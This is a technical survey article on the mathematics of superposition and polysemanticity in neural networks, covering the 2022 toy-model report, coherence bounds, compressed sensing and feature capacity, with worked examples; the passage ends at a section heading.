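# How academic theory took up superposition and polysemanticity after 2022

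## Features, overlapping directions and sparse recovery

In artificial neural networks, superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap, while a later step can still read the features back. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The idea reached a wide audience in September 2022, when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a web report on very small networks that learned to store features this way. Academic theorists have since proved some of its conclusions and disputed others. Their arguments use a small amount of linear algebra, most of it older than the report, and nearly all of it can be shown with three arrows in a plane.

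### From neurons to directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias), and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is its value for a given input. A layer of $m$ neurons maps each input to a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space.

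Some neurons represent a single feature, such as the neurons researchers have found in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, and Elhage and colleagues found that single-feature neurons are rare in large language models.

The alternative is to look for features in directions of activation space. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, supplied the best-known evidence: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In general, let a network represent $n$ features with values $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let feature $i$ have the direction $w_i$, a vector of $m$ numbers. The activation vector is then

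$$h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots + x_nw_n = Wx,$$

where the encoding matrix $W$ has the feature directions as its columns. The claim that real networks store concepts like this is the linear representation hypothesis. It makes only the last step linear. Whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters, and the hypothesis concerns how the network writes down the answer.

Defining a feature in a real network is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favoured "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron". The problem doesn't arise in the toy models, where each feature is one coordinate of the input vector.

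If $n$ exceeds $m$, features cannot each have a neuron to themselves, and some neurons must be polysemantic. The converse does not hold. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small case. Put two features along the two neuron axes of a plane, and each neuron responds to one of them. Rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees, and each neuron responds to both, yet the two directions still meet at a right angle and no information has gone missing. So polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while overlap between directions does not. (The axes are not arbitrary where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some incentive to line up with neurons. They need not do so.)

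### Three directions in a plane

Now take three features in two dimensions, with unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, here $-\tfrac12$ for every pair. The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ is the table of all these inner products:

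$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A decoder is a rule for recovering the feature values from $h$. The simplest one takes the inner product of $h$ with each direction, which gives $W^\top h=W^\top Wx$, and then applies the ReLU. The 2022 toy model adds a bias $b$ before the ReLU, so its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$.

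Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a positive value $t$. Then $W^\top Wx=(t,-\tfrac t2,-\tfrac t2)$, and the ReLU turns this into $(t,0,0)$. Two numbers can thus represent whichever one of the three features is active, exactly and at any positive value. The two entries of $-\tfrac t2$ are interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by another active feature with an overlapping direction. The ReLU removes the interference here because it is all negative, but a purely linear decoder would leave it in place.

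With features 1 and 2 both at value 1 the same steps give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, the right features at half strength. With all three active at the same value $t$,

$$h=t(w_1+w_2+w_3)=(0,0),$$

which is also the activation vector for no features at all. No decoder, however clever, can tell these two inputs apart.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue. A dark red with values $(\tfrac13,0,0)$ and a salmon with values $(1,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ land on the same point of the plane, because adding an equal amount of every colour does not move the point. But if only non-negative mixtures of at most two colours are allowed, each point comes from exactly one mixture, so $w_1+w_2$ can only mean $(1,1,0)$. The information was therefore still there, and the half-strength answer above came from using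 a crude decoder.

Sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input, makes it rare for features to be active together. If each of the three features is active independently with probability $p$, two or more are active together on half of inputs at $p=\tfrac12$, but on only about 0.7 per cent at $p=0.05$. The ReLU decoder is exact on the rest.

Recovery needs the nonlinearity as well as sparsity. Shi and colleagues show this with two features on a line, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$, each taking the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A decoder that applies the ReLU to $h$ and to $-h$ errs only when both features are active. It accounts for a fraction $1-p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which approaches one as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder accounts for half of the variance for any $p$.

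### How little can directions overlap?

With more features than dimensions some overlap is unavoidable, and mathematicians had worked out the minimum long before anyone asked about neural networks. The coherence $\mu$ of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute inner product between two different ones. The Welch bound, from the 1970s, is a floor under it:

$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

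*Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) gives a short proof of the lower bound on $\mu$, which bounds the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix from above and below. The $n$ diagonal entries are 1 and the other $n(n-1)$ are at most $\mu$ in absolute value, so the sum is at most $n+n(n-1)\mu^2$. The sum also equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Since the matrix has trace $n$ and at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, that sum is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues all equal $n/m$, so it is at least $n^2/m$. Combining the two inequalities gives $\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$.

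The proof also shows that equality holds exactly when the eigenvalues are all equal and the off-diagonal entries all have the same absolute value. The first condition means that the vectors form a tight frame, which covers every direction of the space evenly, so that $WW^\top=\tfrac nm I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A set of unit vectors that meets both conditions is an equiangular tight frame.

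The three unit vectors form an equiangular tight frame, since $WW^\top=\tfrac32I$ and every pair has absolute inner product $\tfrac12$. This matches the Welch bound for $n=3$ and $m=2$, which is $\sqrt{1/4}=\tfrac12$, so no three unit vectors in a plane can have lower coherence.

Equiangular tight frames are unusual. In $m$ real dimensions they have at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors, so the limit in the plane is three. Five vectors in a regular pentagon still form a tight frame, but neighbours have inner product 0.31 and non-neighbours $-0.81$, so the coherence is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61. Fickus and Mixon tabulate the sizes for which an equiangular tight frame is known to exist, and their tables have many gaps.

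In high dimensions, many more vectors than dimensions can fit with little overlap. For $m=100$, raising $n$ from 200 to 10,000 raises the Welch bound only from 0.07 to 0.10, and the bound never exceeds $1/\sqrt m$, however large $n$ becomes. The Welch bound is only a lower limit on the largest overlap, but large sets of vectors with small overlaps do exist. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recalls a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma: for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the number of unit vectors that fit into $m$ dimensions with all pairwise inner products below $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2m$.

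Low coherence limits the interference between any two features, but interference adds up as more features become active. The three vectors have the lowest possible coherence and still cancel when all are active. Low coherence alone therefore doesn't let a network use exponentially many features at once.

### Recovering a sparse vector

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape in the mid-2000s, addresses how many features may be active at once. The set-up is the same as above, with different names. An unknown vector $x$ has $n$ entries, at most $k$ of them nonzero. An observer knows the matrix $W$ and the $m$ measurements $h=Wx$, with $m$ far smaller than $n$, and wants to recover $x$. Infinitely many vectors fit the measurements, so the observer has to use the fact that $x$ is sparse.

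Counting gives a first limit. Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010), in *The Gelfand widths of $\ell_p$-balls for $0<p\leq 1$*, note that exact recovery of every $k$-sparse vector needs at least $2k$ measurements. With fewer, some set of $2k$ columns of $W$ is linearly dependent, and one can split the dependency into two different $k$-sparse vectors with the same measurements. The three arrows show it for $k=2$: since $w_1+w_2=-w_3$, the vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ are indistinguishable. (The colour example escaped because it ruled out negative amounts.)

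One way to find the sparsest fit is to try every possible set of active features. *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (2011) states that, for a given vector with $k$ active features, this search needs only $k+1$ random Gaussian measurements. But with $n=1000$ features and $k=10$ active, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets to try.

Basis pursuit is the practical substitute. Among all vectors $z$ that satisfy $Wz=h$, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|z\|_1=|z_1|+\dots+|z_n|$. This sum tends to be smallest for vectors with few nonzero entries, and linear programming can minimise it without searching through every possible set of nonzero entries.

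Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that this works for random measurements, and Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, that it survives noise: the error in the answer is at most proportional to the error in the measurements. With a random Gaussian $W$, the classical result is that

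$$m\ \ge\ C\,k\log(n/k)$$

measurements suffice with high probability, for some constant $C$. Foucart and colleagues proved the matching lower bound. Any encoder and decoder whatever that recover sparse vectors stably need a number of measurements of this order.

The property of $W$ that makes the proof work is restricted isometry. A matrix has it, at order $k$ and with distortion $\delta$, if

$$(1-\delta)\|x\|^2\le\|Wx\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|x\|^2\quad\text{for every } k\text{-sparse } x,$$

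where $\|x\|$ is ordinary length. In words, every small group of columns behaves almost like a set of perpendicular vectors. In the version Levine quotes, basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse vector exactly if $W$ has this property at order $2k$ with $\delta<1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. For the three arrows the distortion at order 2 is exactly $\tfrac12$, so basis pursuit recovers any single active feature, of either sign. At order 3 the vector $(1,1,1)$ goes to zero, $\delta$ is 1, and the guarantee is gone.

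Restricted isometry can guarantee recovery with many more active features than coherence can. Candes and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier coherence-based guarantee, which covers at most $(1/\mu+1)/4$ active features. Since $\mu$ cannot fall much below $1/\sqrt m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$, the earlier guarantee covers at most about 25 active features in a layer of 10,000 neurons. Their theorem allows a number proportional to $m$, up to a logarithmic factor. The same gap between $\sqrt m$ and $m$ appears in the recovery theorems of 2026, where the decoder is again a single layer.

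Some care is needed before applying any of this to networks. A network layer does not solve optimisation problems. It has one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity, so Elhage and colleagues treat the lower bounds of compressed sensing as limits on what their toy model could achieve, and do not expect it to reach them. Their model also fixes the activation probability $p$ in place of a maximum $k$. About $pn$ features are then active on a typical input, and putting $k=pn$ into the bound gives

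$$m\ \gtrsim\ n\,p\log(1/p).$$

The number of features is therefore proportional to the width $m$ when $p$ is fixed, and the apparent exponential growth disappears. The number of features per dimension depends on sparsity. Ignoring the unknown constant, it is about 22 at $p=0.01$ and about 145 at $p=0.001$.

But as Levine stresses, compressed sensing assumes that the observer knows $W$. Someone studying a trained network has the activation vectors but not the feature directions, and must infer the directions and the feature values together. This problem is called dictionary learning.

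### Overlapping codes before 2022

Dictionary learning predates the superposition hypothesis. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted a set of small image patterns to photographs of natural scenes, requiring each patch of a photograph to be described by only a few patterns. The resulting patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like the stimuli that excite cells in the visual cortex. Their method, sparse coding, models each image patch as a sum $h\approx Wx$ with sparse $x$, the same form that the superposition hypothesis assumes for activations.

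Arora and colleagues applied the idea to language in 2018. They found, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount, that the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a sum of vectors, one for each sense, which they called discourse atoms. For "tie", the leading atoms lie near words for clothing and words for competition records. Their work is perhaps the closest precursor, since the vectors came from training on text and nobody designed the overlap.

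Neuroscientists had already found something like polysemantic neurons in animals. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that respond to combinations of task variables instead of one variable each, a property called mixed selectivity. This loosely resembles superposition, and the older term "distributed representation" has made the comparison less clear. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. Four shape neurons and four colour neurons represent the items in a distributed way, and so does a binary code on four neurons, but only the binary code resembles superposition, because it fits sixteen items into four neurons. A population of neurons can also respond to everything and still have perpendicular feature directions, as in the rotated code above.

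The most quantitative forerunner is Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. They studied models of working memory that give each of $n$ symbols a random vector in $m$ dimensions, store a sequence of $k$ symbols as a single sum, and retrieve the symbol at a given position by finding which of the $n$ vectors matches best. The other stored symbols add noise to each comparison, with a signal-to-noise ratio $s=\sqrt{m/k}$. Retrieval is correct if the true symbol scores higher than all $n-1$ others, which happens with probability

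$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(u+s)\big]^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At high accuracy the required $s^2$ grows in proportion to $\log n$, so the width needed is again of order $k\log n$. With 10,000 neurons and an alphabet of 27 symbols, a conservative approximation from the paper gives room for some 350 symbols at 99 per cent accuracy each.

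Such a memory holds about half a bit per neuron. Frady and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to learn its own vectors for the same task, and these did no better than the random ones. Their theory assumes a network built to superpose, though, and doesn't establish whether other networks would overlap their features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea", but they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration that it occurs in neural networks.

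## September 2022: the toy-model report and its claims

The features of the toy model are the coordinates of its input, so Elhage and colleagues could choose their distribution. Each feature is zero with probability $1-p$, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. They then trained small networks to compress these $n$-dimensional inputs into a layer of $m<n$ dimensions and reconstruct them.

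The inputs represent the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The features are sparse because most places in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. They outnumber the dimensions because the world contains so many things to represent. They also differ in importance, since a floppy-ear detector helps a dog-breed classifier more than most detectors would. But "Toy Models of Superposition" describes the uniform distribution of feature values as arbitrary.

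### The loss and its two forces

The network's output is, as before, $x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

The decoder reuses $W$ instead of having its own weights. The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that $W^\top$ would undo $W$ exactly if the feature directions were perpendicular unit vectors, so it should nearly do so when they are nearly perpendicular. Reusing $W$ also makes the network easy to inspect, because the Gram matrix $W^\top W$ and the bias $b$ describe everything it does.

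For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. All features have the same variance $v$, and the best bias takes care of their means, so the expected loss of this linear network is $v$ times

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2\;+\;\sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The formula adapts an older analysis of linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. Its first term falls as features get longer directions, which is the benefit of representing them, and its second term is the penalty for interference. The activation probability $p$ affects only $v$, so making features rarer cannot change which $W$ is best. The best $W$ gives the $m$ most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

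With equal importances, the linear network can overlap its features, but this doesn't lower the loss. Shrinking the three arrows at 120 degrees from the previous section to length $\sqrt{2/3}$ makes the first term $\tfrac13$ and the second $\tfrac23$, for a total of 1. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the third also gives 1, and no linear network with $n=3$ and $m=2$ can achieve a lower loss.

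The ReLU breaks the tie. To see how, group the inputs by the number $k$ of active features:

$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{n}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}L_k,$$

where $L_k$ collects the loss on inputs with exactly $k$ active. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases. For $L_1$, set the one active feature to 1, which leaves

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2.$$

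The two forces are still there, but negative inner products no longer add to the loss, and a slightly negative bias removes the effect of small positive ones. Two features can therefore point in opposite directions without increasing the loss, as long as they are never active together.

Elhage and colleagues argued that $L_0$ and $L_1$ dominate as features become very sparse. This is right for a fixed number of features, but it requires $np$, the average number active at once, to be small. With $n=5$ and $p=0.05$, about 20 per cent of inputs have one active feature and 2 per cent have more. With $n=400$ and $p=0.01$, about 91 per cent have two or more. Their partial answer was that trained networks tend to arrange features so that each interferes with only a few others, so only the number active within one small group matters. This is plausible, but it rests on observations of trained networks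 and doesn't follow from the loss alone.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has $n=2$ and $m=1$. It is easiest when the features are equally important and each has the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the network stores both features in opposite directions, with $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$ and no bias. As in the example from Shi and colleagues, it makes an error only when both features are on. This happens with probability $p^2$ and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$.

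If the network stores only feature 1, it makes an error of 1 whenever feature 2 is on, so its expected loss is $p$. Storing the two features in opposite directions gives a lower loss when $2p^2<p$, or $p<\tfrac12$. But a network that drops feature 2 can do better by using its bias to output the feature's mean, $p$, every time. This reduces the expected loss to the variance, $p(1-p)$, so opposite directions give a lower loss only when $2p<1-p$, or $p<\tfrac13$.

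Both thresholds depend on holding the stored directions at exactly 1 and $-1$ with no bias, and training can adjust both. Give each feature the bias

$$b=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

and the squared length $1-b$. For $p\leq\tfrac12$ the network then reconstructs a feature that is on alone exactly, and the total cost is

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

which is below $p(1-p)$ for every $p<\tfrac12$. At $p=\tfrac13$ it comes to 0.18, against 0.22 for dropping a feature. The advantage shrinks smoothly to nothing at $p=\tfrac12$, so at equal importance the abrupt switch at $\tfrac13$ comes from comparing fixed weights.

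The crossing point also depends on the distribution of feature values. With the uniform values used to train the 2022 networks, and weights again fixed, opposite directions give a loss of $p^2/3$ and replacing a feature by its mean gives $p/3-p^2/4$. The crossing point rises to $p=\tfrac47$. Overlap adds less loss here because two active features with different values don't cancel completely.

### Phase diagrams

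In a trained network, a feature can have no direction, its own dimension, or a direction that overlaps others. Elhage and colleagues mapped which of these happens as sparsity and importance vary. They kept the first feature's importance at 1, varied the importance of the "extra" second feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also drew a theoretical diagram for comparison, which shows which of three fixed configurations has the lowest loss: storing only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

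The on/off case shows the general shape of the region where superposition has the lowest loss. If each feature is active with probability $p$ and the extra feature has importance $r$, the loss is $(1+r)p^2$ with the features in opposite directions, $rp$ without the extra feature, and $p$ without the first one (leaving out the bias). Superposition has the lowest loss when $p$ is below both $r/(1+r)$ and $1/(1+r)$. This region is a wedge, widest where the features matter equally and narrower as either outweighs the other. At $r=10$, features have to be active less than one time in eleven for superposition to have the lowest loss.

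The trained networks showed a similar pattern, with less sharp boundaries. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeated the experiment with a penalty on large weights and also found that the theory roughly matched the trained networks. As the penalty grew, the networks stored one feature or none instead of using superposition.

Elhage and colleagues described the boundaries as first-order phase changes. The loss curves of two configurations cross, so the lowest available loss has a kink at the crossing and the best weights jump. (They used "phase change" loosely, for any sudden change. In physics the term usually refers to a limit of infinite size.)

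Tom McGrath of DeepMind, one of several outside researchers whose comments appear with the report, qualified the claim of a sharp boundary. He calculated the exact loss for $n=2$ and $m=1$, without biases, and found that the best weights change smoothly across part of the diagram, which explains the blur. He also found a solution missing from the theoretical diagram. When features are dense and both matter, the network may give them nearly the same direction, with both weights around $1/\sqrt2$, and fail to distinguish them. The change from opposite directions to this arrangement appeared to be sudden. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions. The sharp boundary is therefore well supported for some versions of the toy model, but less so as a general law.

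With three features in two dimensions, the theoretical diagram compares four configurations. The network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others in opposite directions, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. The diagram omits the equilateral triangle. That omission matters for on/off features of equal importance, each active with probability $p$. The triangle's loss is $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$, compared with $2p^2$ for a pair plus a dedicated dimension, so the triangle is better whenever $p<\tfrac13$. For rare features with uniform values, the triangle is worse, with a loss of about $0.375p^2$ compared with $0.333p^2$. Even in this small case, the best configuration depends on the distribution of feature values, which the experimenters chose arbitrarily.

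Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) later treated larger cases exactly in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They derived a closed formula for the loss and showed that in two dimensions regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

### Pentagons, tetrahedra and other shapes

Larger networks went through the same stages. A network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions stored the two most important features at right angles when the data was dense. At $p=0.2$ it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, which Elhage and colleagues call antipodal pairs. At $p=0.1$ it stored all five in a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only as the data became sparser.

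The best-known experiment used $n=400$ equally important features in $m=30$ dimensions. After training, a feature's direction has length close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 otherwise. The sum of the squared lengths therefore roughly counts the represented features, and $m$ divided by this sum is the number of dimensions per feature. Plotted against sparsity, this number had plateaus at 1 and $\tfrac12$, although one would expect it to fall steadily as features became sparser. On the second plateau, the features formed antipodal pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

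To look at features one at a time, Elhage and colleagues defined a quantity they called feature dimensionality, now also known as feature capacity:

$$\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j=i$, so a represented feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1. A feature in an antipodal pair has capacity $1/(1+1)=\tfrac12$. "Toy Models of Superposition" plots this number for every feature at every sparsity level, and the points cluster at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric shape.

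| Capacity | Shape | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism | 8 | 3 |

A square antiprism is like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. In each row the capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, because the first four shapes are tight frames, and so is a square antiprism of the right height. If $q$ unit vectors form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions, then $WW^\top=\tfrac qd I$, the sum in the denominator is $w_i^\top WW^\top w_i=\tfrac qd$, and the capacity is $\tfrac dq$.

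Small shapes appear in a 30-dimensional space because the features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere. For example, five points spread over an ordinary sphere can form a triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole. The triangle is perpendicular to the line through the poles, so the three features in the triangle have capacity $\tfrac23$ and the two at the poles have capacity $\tfrac12$. The plot has points at those two values and no cluster at their average, $\tfrac35$. The capacities add up to the number of dimensions both in this example and in the efficiently packed networks, and the capacity analysis of October 2022 started from this regularity.

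Several of these shapes are also solutions of the Thomson problem, a question from physics about how electrons that repel one another would settle on the surface of a sphere. The connection comes from $L_1$. Assume equal importances, no bias, and a fixed number of features with directions of length 1. The benefit term is then constant, and only the interference is left to minimise:

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

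This too is a problem of spreading points over a sphere, but feature directions repel only when they are less than 90 degrees apart, whereas electrons repel at every distance. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and $m$ antipodal pairs reach that limit. This partly explains the plateau at $\tfrac12$, since packing in more features makes some positive interference unavoidable. A pentagon has positive interference between neighbours, and the trained networks countered it with slightly negative biases. Below the limit, many arrangements have zero repulsion, including triangles and tetrahedra, and the choice between them depends on inputs with several active features. The Thomson problem is therefore a guide to which shapes to look for, but it doesn't predict which one a network will learn.

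The shapes can persist when some features are moderately rarer than others. Elhage and colleagues started with five features in a pentagon at $p=0.05$ and made one of them rarer, which drew its neighbours towards it and stretched the pentagon. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs that left it out. Near the switch, gradient descent often got stuck in the wrong shape, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result. In other experiments, correlated features tended to end up perpendicular or side by side.

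In one network that ended with antipodal pairs, the capacities of individual features jumped between values during training, and the loss fell sharply at each jump. A possible reason is that, in McGrath's exact solution, the loss has two separate minima for some settings, so a feature could move from one to the other.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to other networks. Elhage and colleagues thought some of the geometry looked "too elegant to be true". Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the shapes come out cleaner when more features share the same space and when training runs longer. Features in real networks vary widely in importance and frequency, so there is no particular reason to expect regular polytopes there.

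### From directions to neurons

None of these results concerns individual neurons, because rotating the hidden space leaves the toy model's output unchanged. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU on the hidden layer, which ties the features to that layer's axes. They gave this network five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance, each active with probability $p$. When $p$ was at least 0.5, each neuron responded to a single feature. With $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At $p=0.04$ and below, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

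Single-feature and polysemantic neurons can thus coexist in one layer, as researchers had seen in image classifiers. But the experiment's designers pointed out a weakness. Copying the input needs no nonlinearity in the hidden layer. If the network has hidden biases, it learns to make them all positive, so the neurons behave linearly and the added ReLU does nothing. They therefore moved on to computing absolute values, a task that does need the ReLU.

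### The appeal to compressed sensing

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues proved that the lower bound of order $k\log(n/k)$ on the width $m$ applies to their toy model. They assumed that the network reconstructs its inputs to within a small error and that its encoding matrix has the restricted isometry property at order $k$. The proof turns the network into a compressed-sensing algorithm, which runs the network, keeps the $k$ largest outputs, and solves for the vector that has only those features active and fits the measurements $h$. A known bound on all such algorithms then applies.

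The theorem does not guarantee that training produces such a network, and its assumptions exclude much of what happened in the experiments. The toy networks often dropped features. When a network drops feature $i$, $w_i=0$, so an input with only that feature active maps to zero, and restricted isometry fails at order 1.

Compressed sensing also has sharp transitions between settings where recovery almost always works and settings where it almost always fails. Elhage and colleagues noted the parallel with their phase diagrams but could not connect the two, because the transitions in compressed sensing concern the whole vector, while those in the phase diagrams concern one feature at a time. In 2022, compressed sensing made it plausible that a narrow layer could hold many sparse features, but no theorem showed that trained weights would allow anyone to recover them.

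### What the report concluded

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but they did say which results they would bet on. Their main conclusions were these:

1. Trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions, provided the features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. They thought this likely to generalise.
2. Both single-feature and polysemantic neurons can form, sometimes in the same layer. They thought this likely to generalise too, partly because image classifiers have more polysemantic neurons in later layers, where features are presumably rarer.
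3. Networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The evidence was the absolute-value task, and they left open whether it was representative. They did go on to conjecture that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones.
4. A phase change governs whether a feature is in superposition. They gave no verdict on whether this generalises, but took hope from it, because a sharp boundary would mean that some networks have no superposition at all.
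5. Overlapping features form regular shapes, with capacities at particular fractions, and correlations between features distort the arrangement. They considered this much more uncertain.
6. Features jump between capacities during training, so a smooth loss curve in a large network may consist of many small jumps. This was also much more uncertain.
7. Superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. They thought that "perhaps" this would generalise.
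8. Mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their neurons on each input, should have less superposition. This was a conjecture, and they ran no such network to test it.

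## October 2022: capacity as a budget shared among features

Elhage and colleagues had observed, but not proved, that the capacities of efficiently packed features add up to the width $m$. A month later, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), most of them at Redwood Research, proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that the total can never exceed $m$. They treated capacity as a fixed budget and asked how to divide it among the features to get the lowest loss.

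### A fraction of a dimension

The 2022 report originally wrote feature dimensionality with the unit vector $\hat w_i=w_i/\|w_i\|$. Multiplying top and bottom by $\|w_i\|^2$ gives the form that Scherlis and colleagues call capacity:

$$\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=C_i.$$

A feature with $w_i=0$ has capacity 0 by convention. For unit vectors, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2 for an antipodal pair, $\tfrac32$ for a triangle and $\tfrac52$ for a pentagon, so each feature has capacity $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac23$ or $\tfrac25$ respectively.

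If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between the true value $x_i$ of feature $i$ and the inner product $w_i\cdot h$ used to read it.

To prove the bound, write $G=W^\top W$ for the Gram matrix, $g_i$ for its $i$-th column, and $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The numerator of $C_i$ is $G_{ii}^2$ and the denominator is $\|g_i\|^2$, so

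$$C_i=(u_i\cdot e_i)^2,\qquad u_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}.$$

The unit vectors $u_i$ all lie in the column space of $G$, whose dimension is the rank of $W$. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto that space. Then $u_i\cdot e_i=u_i\cdot Pe_i$, which is at most the length of $Pe_i$, so $C_i\le\|Pe_i\|^2=P_{ii}$. Summing over the features gives the trace of $P$, which is the dimension of the space it projects onto:

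$$\sum_i C_i\ \le\ \sum_i P_{ii}\ =\ \operatorname{rank}W\ \le\ m.$$

A layer can fall short of this bound. Two unit vectors in a plane, 45 degrees apart, each have capacity $1/(1+\tfrac12)=\tfrac23$, for a total of $\tfrac43$ out of 2. The layer still preserves all the information, because the two directions are linearly independent, so a linear decoder other than $W^\top$ recovers both features exactly.

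In an appendix, Scherlis and colleagues proposed an alternative definition of capacity that avoids this oddity. It equals the $P_{ii}$ of the proof, so it always sums to the rank of $W$, and both features in the example get a capacity of 1. They suspected that it measures what the best linear decoder can achieve but said they hadn't checked. It does when the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and $W$ has full rank, because the best linear prediction of $x_i$ from $h$ then explains a fraction $w_i^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}w_i$ of the variance of $x_i$, which equals $P_{ii}$. The two definitions agree whenever the ordinary capacities add up to $m$. A drawback of the alternative is that it jumps more abruptly as $W$ changes.

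### How to spend the budget

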